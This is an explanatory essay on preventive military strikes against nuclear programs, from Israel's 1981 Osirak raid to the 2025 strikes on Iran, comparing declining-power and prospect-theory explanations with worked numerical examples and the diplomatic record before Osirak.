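# Preventive Strikes on Nuclear Weapons Programs, from Osirak in 1981 to Iran in 2025

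## What is a preventive strike, and why do nuclear programs create closing windows?

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The best-known modern examples are air raids on nuclear programs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, and on 6 September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran, with the country's uranium plants among the main targets, and on 22 June the United States sent bombers too. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again from February 2026. None of the three target countries had a nuclear weapon when it was attacked. Each time, the case for acting included the claim that a strike was still possible but soon would not be.

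### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. The attacker expects that a later war, or a later negotiation under the threat of one, would go worse. In a preemptive strike, the attacker believes that an enemy attack is imminent and wants to land the first blow. Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967 is the standard example, and there are very few others. Levy adds that a government that preempts does not want the war but sees no way to avoid it, whereas a government acting preventively wants to fight soon to avoid a worse war later.

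Most shifts in power are slow, and states often live with them. Levy argues that a limited shift is likeliest to provoke force when it would carry the rival across a military threshold. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold, and he cites the raids of 1981 and 2007. (Why some governments then act is a matter of dispute between a theory of rational fear of decline and a theory about the psychology of losses.)

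By these definitions all the raids were preventive, but governments rarely use the word. The Israeli military called its 2025 attack a preemptive strike, as lawyers writing for Just Security, an American law and policy forum, noted. Meron (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron at the plenary*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Iran posed an "existential and imminent threat" to Israel and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The two claims are hard to reconcile, because Iran could not be about to use a weapon it had yet to acquire. Meron had a stronger case for an imminent threat from missiles, since Iran had fired hundreds of them at Israel the year before. American officials stretched the meaning of "imminent" further in 2026. According to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack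 Against Iran*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the Iranian threat imminent because Israel was about to attack and Iran would probably hit American bases in reply.

The line between preemption and prevention is blurred mostly for legal reasons. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, preemption "is not controversial" but prevention is. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that lawyers broadly accept force against an armed attack when clear evidence shows it coming in the reasonably near future, but not against a capability that someone might use one day. He recalls that even the United States treated the 1981 raid as unlawful, and finds that the 2025 strikes resembled preventive war far more than self-defence. Silverstone (2019), in *The Enduring False Promise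 of Preventive War*, complains that politicians and the press also blurred the two terms over Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

A minority of states and lawyers hold that waiting for an imminent attack makes no sense when the attack might be nuclear, and that the test should be whether the defender has reached its last window of opportunity. Gill replies that this test would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. The lawyers at Just Security argued instead that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict and the campaign was a new phase of it. Whatever its merits, the last-window test gives any government that wants to strike a legal reason to announce that a window is closing, so such announcements need to be checked against the technical evidence.

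### The plutonium route

A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and there are two practical choices: plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

Plutonium is made in reactors, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). More than 99 percent of natural uranium is U-238, an isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Inside a running reactor, some U-238 atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 over hours and days. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel along with highly radioactive waste, and a separate reprocessing plant has to extract it. International inspectors assume that a first, simple bomb requires eight kilograms of plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government that wants a plutonium bomb must therefore build and fuel a reactor, run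 it until enough plutonium accumulates, then unload the fuel and reprocess it. Holdren writes that reprocessing is more demanding and dangerous than uranium enrichment, and harder to hide.

The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the reactor at Al-Kibar as gas-cooled and modelled on North Korea's plant at Yongbyon. This type of reactor runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enrichment plant. Syria disguised the building with thin outer walls and a false roof, but it still had to lay pipes to the Euphrates for cooling water, and all the essential equipment was in one hall.

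That makes an unfinished reactor an unusually good target. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but once the chain reaction starts, the reactor becomes "hot" as far more dangerous products build up in the core, and a bomb could scatter them across the countryside. The Israeli government's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), written the day after the Osirak raid, gave two possible dates for start-up, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. It argued that no Israeli government could contemplate bombing the reactor after that, because the fallout would hurt tens of thousands of people in Baghdad. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister in 2007, had a similar concern about Syria's al-Kibar reactor. According to the Washington Institute, he wanted to destroy it before an attack could contaminate the Euphrates, and a book review from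 the Hudson Institute says the Syrians were due to load fuel within a few months.

This deadline has a rough date, so it is easier to check than most claims about the future. It is also partly self-imposed, because bombs would wreck a running reactor too. "Impossible" here means that the attacker would not accept the contamination.

More troubling, the deadline comes early. When a reactor starts up, its owner still has to produce the plutonium, extract it and build a weapon around it, and much of the evidence about the owner's intentions would come from those later steps. At the *Background Briefing*, the officials had high confidence that al-Kibar was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons. They believed it was, because they could think of no other use for it, but they knew of no reprocessing plant in the area and had not detected the other parts of a weapons program. An attacker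 who waits for better proof of intent will probably get it only after the reactor is radioactive.

### The enrichment route

The other route starts from U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. It makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Operators feed a uranium gas into centrifuges that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Molecules containing the slightly heavier U-238 drift outward, and the gas near the axis, now richer in U-235, passes to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands together.

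Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent uranium-235. At 20 percent, the material counts as highly enriched, and a bomb becomes possible in theory, though it would be very bulky. Weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more.

These percentages understate how much of the enrichment work has been done. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, at 20 percent there are 4, and at 60 percent there is less than one, so most of the U-238 is gone by 5 percent. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Holdren calculates that producing a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes 202 units starting from natural uranium, 58 from 5 percent material and only 5.3 from 60 percent material. This means that 71 percent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent, and 97 percent by the time it reaches 60 percent.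 The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about nine-tenths is done at 20 percent.

A weapon does not require uranium enriched to 90 percent. Soon after the strikes on Iran, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) stressed that uranium at 60 percent can be used without further enrichment. By the estimates Holdren cites, a simple design using 60 percent uranium would give about a quarter of the explosive yield for the same mass. Getting the same yield would take roughly four times the mass, which would make the bomb too heavy for a missile.

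Analysts track such a program by its breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that breakout time depends on enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of the stockpile. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited all three to keep breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". Holdren's figures make that estimate plausible. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching all of it to 93 percent would produce enough for 11 to 14 weapons and take about 1,500 units of enrichment work. Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 units a year,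 so on paper this would take about nine days.

Breakout time does not include the time needed to make the bomb itself, which involves casting uranium metal and building explosives that compress it evenly. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that this would take Iran about a year, and the top US general, Mark Milley, estimated several months in 2023. Breakout estimates also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought a secret site more likely. A short breakout time means that outsiders would get little warning, but it is not evidence that a country has decided to build a bomb. US intelligence agencies said publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

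The window for striking an enrichment program narrows mostly by degrees, with no single event comparable to a reactor's startup. Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom, where only the heaviest American bombs had much chance of reaching it. Even a few scattered centrifuges can matter. By Holdren's numbers, one percent of Iran's pre-war machines and a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60 percent would yield material for three bombs in about four and a half months. American officials also judged that returning to the 2015 limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Bombing does not remove that knowledge, and Levy warns that a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years.

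Because the window has no fixed closing date, leaders have a lot of freedom to decide when the last moment to strike has come. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025), Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to strike Iran as early as 2010–2012, but the defense establishment held him back. By 2025 the target had become harder to destroy, but Israel could still attack it.

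### Windows on the attacker's side

An attacker can also face a deadline because its own advantages will not last. In 2025 Israel had several such advantages. The Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* lists an Iranian airspace that US officials called "essentially naked", the damage done in October 2024 to Iran's production of missile fuel, and the fall of Bashar al-Assad that December, which opened Syrian airspace on the route to Iran. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* adds the weakening of Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran's allies on Israel's borders, and a sympathetic president in Washington. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* likewise links the American decision to a "rare window" that months of Israeli strikes on Iran's air defenses had created. In 1981 Iraq was distracted by its war with Iran, and Israel was to hold an election about three weeks after the raid, so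 Prime Minister Menachem Begin could not count on being in office for a later attempt.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune dates the threat from Iran back decades but says the window for a strike opened only in autumn 2024. A target's nuclear progress can narrow an attacker's opportunity to strike but does not normally create one, so the window probably opened because the attacker's ability to strike had improved.

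The two kinds of window support different arguments. If the target's progress is about to put it out of reach, waiting gives up the option to strike, and a government can at least argue that it has to act. If the enemy's radars are down for now, an attack is easier and less risky, but that doesn't make it necessary. Leaders naturally talk in public about the target. In *Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) spoke of enriched uranium for nine bombs and of new Iranian steps to turn it into weapons. Analysts explaining the same decision also wrote at length about air defenses and allies.

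In practice the two are hard to separate. Iran's efforts to restart missile production in 2025 were progress by the target, and they also brought an Israeli advantage closer to its end. A government sincerely afraid of a rival's program would still wait for the most favorable moment to attack, so good timing alone does not show that the fear was a pretext.

The table gives the window claimed for each strike. For al-Kibar it comes from later accounts, because Israel kept silent at the time.

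| Date | Target | Stage reached | Attacker | Window claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Not yet running; start-up expected in July or September | Israel | Government of Israel: once the reactor was hot, bombing would spread fallout over Baghdad |
| 6 September 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Nearly complete, no fuel loaded; start-up weeks to months away | Israel | Hudson Institute: once fuel was in the core, bombing would contaminate the Euphrates |
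| From 13 June 2025 | Iranian nuclear sites, military leaders and missile forces | 440 kg of uranium at 60 percent; breakout probably under a week; no known decision to build a bomb | Israel | Meron: last opportunity to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons |
| 22 June 2025 | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran | As above, after nine days of Israeli attacks | United States | CSIS: the chance to stop an Iranian bomb was closing while Iran's air defenses were weak |

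## What do the two theories predict when a window is closing?

A closing window gives a government reason to decide soon, but the government can still decide not to strike. Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, or later China, to stop it from building nuclear weapons. A theory of preventive strikes therefore has to explain why some governments take the risk of attacking and others accept a nuclear-armed rival.

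In declining-power theory, a government fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later and cannot trust its rival's promises about future behavior. Prospect theory comes from psychology experiments and concerns how a choice looks to the person making it. People facing a sure loss often prefer a gamble that is worse on average, because it gives them some chance of losing nothing.

### Why promises fail when power is shifting

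War is wasteful, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Levy described the preventive motive for war in a 1987 article, and Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why bargaining may not remove it. A rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, which is known as a commitment problem.

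Suppose, for example, that two states divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region, in each of two periods. The rising state makes the offers. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability p1 and a war in the second with a lower probability, p2. A war in the first period settles both periods, so the winner gets 2. War in either period reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

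In the second period the declining state could get p2 − c by fighting, so the rising state offers that. In the first period the rising state can offer at most everything, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c to the declining state, while fighting now is worth 2p1 − c. The c terms cancel, so the declining state fights if 2p1 − p2 > 1.

If the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the left side is 1.2. War follows, because the rising state would have to hand over 1.2 in the first period to keep the peace and has only 1 to give. If the chance is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.7, the left side is 0.9, and the rising state can keep the peace by handing over nine-tenths of the first period's prize.

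War in the 0.8-to-0.4 case is wasteful for both sides. If war takes 0.2 from each, the declining state expects 1.4 from fighting now and the rising state expects 0.2, so both would be better off splitting the total 1.5 to 0.5. But that split requires the rising state to leave its rival 0.5 in the second period, when the rival could get only 0.2 by fighting. The rising state would not leave that much, and both sides know this in advance.

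Neither side in this account has misjudged the balance of power or the other's intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect an attack. His example is 1914, when Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. One way to avoid war is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. The limits that Iran accepted in 2015 can be read this way.

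In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that several kinds of war share a mechanism, in which fighting breaks out when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what is left to share after each side has received what it could get by fighting. In his version of the preventive case, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps what peace saves and has more reason to wait, and the costs of war no longer cancel out. If both sides care enough about the future, war is certain when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the odds of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. The theory therefore applies mainly to large, rapid shifts.

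A rival's first nuclear weapon is an obvious candidate for such a shift. But Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and Fearon thinks that in 1914 it mainly made Germany's leaders more willing to take risks. Electoral politics can also discourage preventive war, because a leader who starts a war suffers the political damage at once, while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor.

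### When the rival can arm in secret

In these models the balance of power shifts on its own, as it might through economic growth. But a government chooses to pay for a nuclear program, years before it gets a weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built that choice into the theory and found that if the other side can see the program perfectly, there is no war, however large the shift in power would have been. The other side can credibly threaten to destroy the program, so the government expects to lose its investment and does not make it.

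When a nuclear program might go undetected, a government may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the bomb only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose a strike always works and does the attacker 10 units of harm, but prevents 100 units of harm if the suspected program is real. A government that cares only about expected value will strike whenever it thinks the chance of a real program is above 10 percent. It would therefore strike at 11 percent, even though it believes the target probably has no program.

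Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that are not arming. An effective threat deters most governments from trying to arm. But the attacker cannot see which ones have complied, and if it never acted on suspicion, secret programs would become attractive again. So it sometimes attacks states it suspects, many of which are not arming.

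Nuclear programs are only partly visible in this sense, because a government can hide a decision to build a weapon even when others can see the buildings.

The main application is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop a nuclear program that turned out not to exist. In a plain-language summary of the article, Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government could have made this mistake. Washington could not verify that Iraq had disarmed, expected the war to cost little, and feared that Saddam Hussein could not be removed once he had nuclear weapons. The political scientist David Lake disagrees, arguing that the American government failed to get the best information on the war's likely cost and ignored evidence that the Iraqi programs had ended, which looks more like self-delusion than calculation.

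The rationalist account is weakest at explaining the timing of the Iraq war, since suspicions about Iraq were already old in 2003. Debs and Monteiro say that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the administration more sensitive to unlikely disasters. They cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government was to treat certain low-probability threats as if they were certain. They concede that a rationalist framework cannot explain where preferences come from. But treating one percent as a certainty is a way of handling probabilities, which psychologists have studied extensively, rather than a preference in the usual sense.

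### A test for a strike

A war in these models settles the dispute for good. An air raid rarely does, since the target can rebuild. Levy lists what matters for a limited strike: whether it is likely to work, how the target will respond, and how long rebuilding will take. A simple test puts these together. A strike is worth its cost if

success odds × years of delay × harm per year > cost of the strike.

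Harm per year is the harm from living with a nuclear-armed rival, including the chance that it uses the bomb and whatever it can extract by threatening to. The harm from striking covers retaliation, diplomatic damage and the risk of a wider war. If a strike has a 0.7 probability of success, would delay the program by five years and would prevent 10 units of harm a year, it is worth 35 and passes the test when the harm from striking is 20. If the target can rebuild in two years, the strike is worth only 14 and fails.

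The harm figure is the hardest to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, Debs and Monteiro used their own theory to argue against bombing Iran. They judged the drawbacks of a strike to be large, because key sites were deep underground or near cities, and the harm from a nuclear Iran to be fairly low, because the United States and Israel could deter it. They also expected the program to continue after a limited strike and perhaps to intensify. If a raid makes the target try harder, the target could even get a bomb sooner, which would make the years of delay negative.

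Even if a strike passes the test, the attacker must still choose between striking now and waiting a year. During that year, negotiations may succeed or the suspicion may prove false, making a strike unnecessary. If the chance of that is q, and the rival cannot finish a bomb during the year, then striking now in the example above is worth 35(1 − q) − 20, since the attacker loses the 20 even if the program would have stopped anyway. If waiting lowers the chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.6, a later strike is worth 30 − 20 = 10. The attacker needs that strike only if the program continues, so waiting is worth 10(1 − q). Waiting is better when q is above 20 percent.

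If the window closes completely, waiting has no value, and striking now remains the better choice until q reaches about 43 percent. A government can therefore justify a strike on much weaker evidence when a reactor is about to start operating than when an enrichment program becomes a little harder to hit each year.

### Prospect theory and the sure loss

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account in which a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). Sensitivity falls with distance from the reference point, so going from a loss of 900 to a loss of 1,000 feels like a smaller step than going from no loss to a loss of 100. People also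 give extra weight to outcomes that are certain (the certainty effect).

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts of money. All 25 mostly took the gamble when the chance of a loss was 50% or higher, and mostly avoided it when the chance of a gain was that high. When the probabilities were small, most of the students did the opposite, gambling for gains and paying to avoid losses.

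The value of a loss of size x, in their equations, is −2.25 × x^0.88. The 2.25 measures loss aversion, and an exponent below 1 makes each further unit of loss matter less. A loss with probability p gets the decision weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

These figures are medians. For gains, the value is simply x^0.88 and 0.61 replaces 0.69.

Now suppose a leader regards a rival without the bomb as normal. If the leader waits, the rival gets the bomb, which is a certain loss of 50. If the leader strikes, there is a 40 percent chance of no loss and a 60 percent chance that the raid fails and the rival retaliates, for a loss of 95. The expected loss is 50 from waiting and 57 from striking, so a leader who maximizes expected value waits.

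Under prospect theory, the sure loss of 50 has a value of about −70. A loss of 95 has a value of about −124, but its 60 percent probability gets a weight of only 0.52. Striking therefore has a value of about −64, which is better than −70, so the leader strikes.

The gamble comes from the curve of the value function and the extra weight on certainty. The curve alone would not be enough, because with unweighted probabilities striking would be worth −74 and the leader would wait. Probability weighting alone would barely tip the choice toward striking, at −49.2 against −50 for waiting. Loss aversion, a common explanation for such gambles, plays no part here because both options contain only losses, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies both and cancels.

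Loss aversion matters once the leader has come to accept a nuclear rival. The physical outcomes are the same as before, but the reference point has moved, so waiting is now worth 0, a successful strike is a gain of 50, and a failed strike is a loss of 45. With the same weighting, the gain contributes about 12 and the loss about −33. Striking is therefore worth about −22, and the leader waits.

The choice also depends on whether the loss from waiting looks certain. If the leader instead thinks waiting brings an even chance of losing 100 or losing nothing, the expected loss is still 50. But under prospect theory the value of waiting is then about −59, which is better than the −64 from striking.

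| How the leader sees the choice | Value of waiting | Value of striking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | −50 | −57 | Wait |
| Prospect theory: waiting is a sure loss of 50 | −70 | −64 | Strike |
| Prospect theory: waiting is an even chance of losing 100 | −59 | −64 | Wait |
| Prospect theory: leader already accepts a nuclear rival | 0 | −22 | Wait |

Prospect theory is thus much narrower than the slogan that people gamble when they are losing. It predicts this gamble for a leader who has not accepted the rival's bomb and who thinks it is practically inevitable without a strike. Even then, the margin is small. In this example, a leader who maximizes expected value needs at least a 47 percent chance of success to strike, while the prospect-theory leader needs about 33 percent, so the two theories make different predictions only between those thresholds. The exact thresholds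 depend on numbers that came from students considering sums of a few hundred dollars at most, so they illustrate the size of the effect but can't be used to predict what a real cabinet would do.

### Hawkish biases

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon 2009) applied these findings to war. Renshon had earlier written a book on the psychology of preventive war that included the 1981 raid as a case. Kahneman and Renshon argue that almost all the biases psychologists had recently documented favor hawks, because they make a hawkish adviser's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. Most people, for example, prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $900, although the expected values are equal. Kahneman and Renshon think the certainty effect is probably a more important cause of this preference than the curve of the value function, which is consistent with the worked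 choice above.

They explain why a leader might keep using an outdated reference point. People absorb a gain almost at once but adjust to a loss slowly. In one classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to give it up, while students without one valued it at $3.50. They also give the example of captured territory. The state that took it soon treats it as its own, while the state that lost it still regards the old border as normal, so both see themselves as defending against a loss. A nuclear program could easily have the same effect, because its owner would count any dismantling as a loss while its neighbor would still regard having no program as normal.

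Another bias makes a possible loss look certain. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people had a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage of a game, and had to choose beforehand whether they would then get a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. Of these people, 74 percent chose the sure $30. When the same bets appeared in a single stage, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the $45. The first group largely ignored the chance that the game would end early. Kahneman and Renshon see this pseudo-certainty in Israeli arguments against returning the Sinai to Egypt in the 1970s. The territory would certainly help Israel if there was a war, but keeping it also affected whether there would be one. The equivalent error in a nuclear case is to dwell on what a rival would do with a bomb and overlook the chance that it never builds one.

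Other biases on their list distort the inputs to the strike test rather than the leader's attitude to risk, so a leader who has them could reason correctly from wrong estimates. Overconfidence raises the estimated odds of success. In a wargame experiment they cite, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves, although the effect was statistically significant only for men. People also tend to blame an adversary's hostile acts on its character and overlook the pressures on it, so they expect more harm from letting it grow stronger.

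It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real decisions. The experiments that established the biases did not involve international conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon say that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any given decision. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon said he did not think biases were the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

### What would tell the theories apart

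The most direct evidence would be a leader who knowingly accepted poor odds. A strike that fails the strike test on the figures the leader believed at the time looks like a gamble to escape a loss. The leader's own figures matter because an overconfident leader may strike in the mistaken belief that the odds are excellent, without any special taste for risk.

The timing of a strike is a second clue to which theory is right. If declining-power theory is right, a government that has been holding back should become much more willing to strike when it expects a strike to bring fewer losses or a better chance of success. A prospect-theory leader also prefers good odds to bad ones, but cares less about the difference. Raising the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent lowers the probability of failure by 20 points but lowers its decision weight by only about 13. Such a leader should react more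 to news that makes a feared loss seem certain. So a raid soon after the collapse of the enemy's air defenses favors declining-power theory, while a raid that follows bad news about the target, with no change in what the attacker's air force can do, is easier to explain by prospect theory. The test is rough, because bad news can also rationally raise a leader's estimate of the harm.

It would also help to compare ministers in the same cabinet who read the same intelligence and reached different conclusions. Comparing two governments is less useful, because a bomb that threatens one may hardly matter to the other. A rationalist would look for differences in the ministers' estimates or in what each stood to lose politically. If there are none, a difference in reference points becomes a serious explanation. One minister may have privately accepted that the rival will get the bomb, while the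 other still treats it as a loss to be prevented.

Evidence of framing has to come from private records such as minutes and diaries. In public, leaders will call the danger certain whatever they believe, because certainties persuade people better than probabilities. If leaders privately discuss odds, repair times and retaliation, that would point to declining-power theory. If they repeatedly talk of an intolerable certainty and show little interest in the odds of success, that would point to prospect theory. Even minutes need some caution, because ministers also perform for each other.

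Finally, the theories differ on how a government behaves after its rival gets the bomb. On a rationalist view, it should stop considering an attack when an attack is no longer worthwhile. If it stops while the costs and odds are much the same as before, its reference point has probably moved. If it keeps considering desperate measures after they have become hopeless, it has probably not adjusted to the loss. But a working bomb usually makes an attack far more dangerous just as people begin to get used to it, so most cases will fit both theories.

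Claims that a threat is existential, like those Israel made about Iran in 2025, make the two theories harder to tell apart. In the worked choice, waiting meant a loss of 50, and a failed strike added 45 to that. If the loss from waiting rises to 1,000 and a failed strike still adds 45, a leader who maximizes expected value will strike with only a 5 percent chance of success. Accepting terrible odds is then no evidence of a psychological effect. Calling a threat existential can also affect how a leader frames the choice, since a leader who believes that the state will certainly perish sees waiting as a sure loss. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 has been explained in both ways. The political scientist Dale Copeland describes it as a desperate preventive war by a state that expected economic and military decline. Levy considers it a good example of leaders accepting risk because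 their future looked bleak, and both descriptions may be true.

Levy thinks prospect theory may help explain preventive war, and adds that people discount future gains more heavily than future losses, which would give a coming decline more weight in their decisions. But in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), he accepts what the experiments show about their subjects and questions whether the results hold in foreign policy. An experimenter offers a choice between a sure thing and a gamble with stated odds, whereas a government seldom has a risk-free option, and even doing nothing is a gamble. This objection applies directly to the worked choice, where the decision to strike depended on waiting being a sure loss.

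Governments also tend to discuss risks in words such as "likely" and "remote". An experiment in *Context, Methods, Numbers, And Words* gave some support to prospect theory, but the results depended on which set of verbal probabilities was used. And the theory describes one person's choice, whereas a decision to strike usually involves a cabinet and an adversary whose reply depends on what the cabinet does.

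Prospect theory's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available, so their equations don't determine whether a prime minister compares the future with conditions last year, with a rival that has no nuclear program, or with the bomb that advisers say is coming. A historian who knows the raid happened can always pick a reference point that makes it look like an attempt to avoid a loss. The explanation is convincing only if evidence from before the decision shows which reference point the leader used.

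## Why did Israel bomb Iraq's reactor in June 1981?

Some of the best evidence from before the decision to raid Osirak is in American diplomatic cables. Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, met Prime Minister Menachem Begin several times in 1980 to discuss the reactor. Two days after the raid, Lewis summarized those talks in a cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), and quoted the warnings he had sent home at the time. The talks had left him with no doubt that Israel would destroy the reactor before it started operating.

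### The French reactor and the campaign to stop it

Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, asked France for a reactor in the mid-1970s. Ford (2005) writes in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* that Iraq first wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which is well suited to making plutonium, but France could not supply one. Iraq settled for a research reactor fueled with uranium enriched to about 93 percent. This gave it two possible sources of bomb material, the fuel itself and any plutonium the reactor made. In September 1975 Hussein called the deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", though he acknowledged that its declared purpose was different. Iraq bought the reactor in 1976 and construction began in 1979, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a history by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

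Israel objected before the contract was final. Its foreign minister raised the matter in Paris in April 1975, and a succession of ministers and ambassadors later repeated the complaint. In 1977 Israel asked France to supply Iraq with Caramel, a fuel made with uranium enriched to a much lower level. The French government replied that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had not ordered it.

Other governments also declined to help. By Ford's account, an Iranian official refused in 1977 to join Israel in raising the alarm because doing so would draw attention to Iran's similar plans. In September 1980, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, said France's promises would have to be enough. The next month, a British minister told Parliament that he saw no grounds to press France to break its contracts, since Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the fuel was under international safeguards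 (Hansard 1980).

Meanwhile, attackers were targeting the project in Europe. In April 1979 an explosion at La Seyne-sur-Mer, in France, hit reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq. In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Meshad, the Egyptian-born scientist who ran Iraq's nuclear program, in a Paris hotel. Two months later three bombs went off at an Italian company that was making laboratories for handling spent fuel. The history in Shafaq News attributes the 1979 sabotage and the killing to Israel. Ford is more cautious, noting that the French police never caught the saboteurs. Time's *Attack*, published soon after the raid, reported only that the French suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

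France also took secret precautions, including irradiating the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle and so hard to divert to a bomb. French officials told Washington about these measures, but it is unclear whether anyone told Israel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) presents the declassified papers as a strong sign that the Europeans had already contained Iraq's ambitions. If Israel did not know about the precautions, its fear came partly from missing information, much as in Debs and Monteiro's account of attacks on programs the attacker can only partly see.

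### Begin's appeals to Carter

The first French fuel shipment reached Iraq in July 1980. It contained about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, out of 72 kilograms planned over six shipments, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Opera*. On 17 July Begin asked to see Lewis and talked only about Iraq. He wanted President Jimmy Carter to stop further uranium shipments before it was "too late". Lewis told Washington that unless French policy changed, Israel would probably act alone, possibly within six months, and he did not rule out an air strike.

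Lewis brought back a reply on 22 August. Begin was unconvinced and distrusted French motives, and he ended the discussion with a brief statement of the commitment problem: "Israel does not intend to rely on promises." The promises came from France and the United States. Iraq had offered Israel none and did not recognize it as a state. In *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, a White House memorandum, Feith and Allen (1981) noted that Iraqi officials told the Americans that August that Iraq and Israel had been at war since 1948. Israel therefore had no way to bargain with Iraq directly and could only try to influence Iraq's suppliers.

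On 17 December Lewis gave Begin a fuller briefing. He said the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but the program was larger and moving faster than Iraq needed, and Washington believed Iraq wanted the option of building them. American and Israeli experts largely agreed on how far the program had progressed but differed slightly on when Iraq could explode a device. Lewis also warned that a hasty attack would badly set back peace in the region. Begin said he was still deeply worried that diplomacy was failing.

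Lewis asked for permission to brief Begin every two or three months, and urged that the incoming Reagan administration be told how serious the matter was. But the talks stopped, and neither Begin nor the Americans asked for another meeting. Reagan's advisers seem to have known nothing of the earlier warnings when the raid came. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent. That is possible, but he may also have stopped asking because he expected a refusal.

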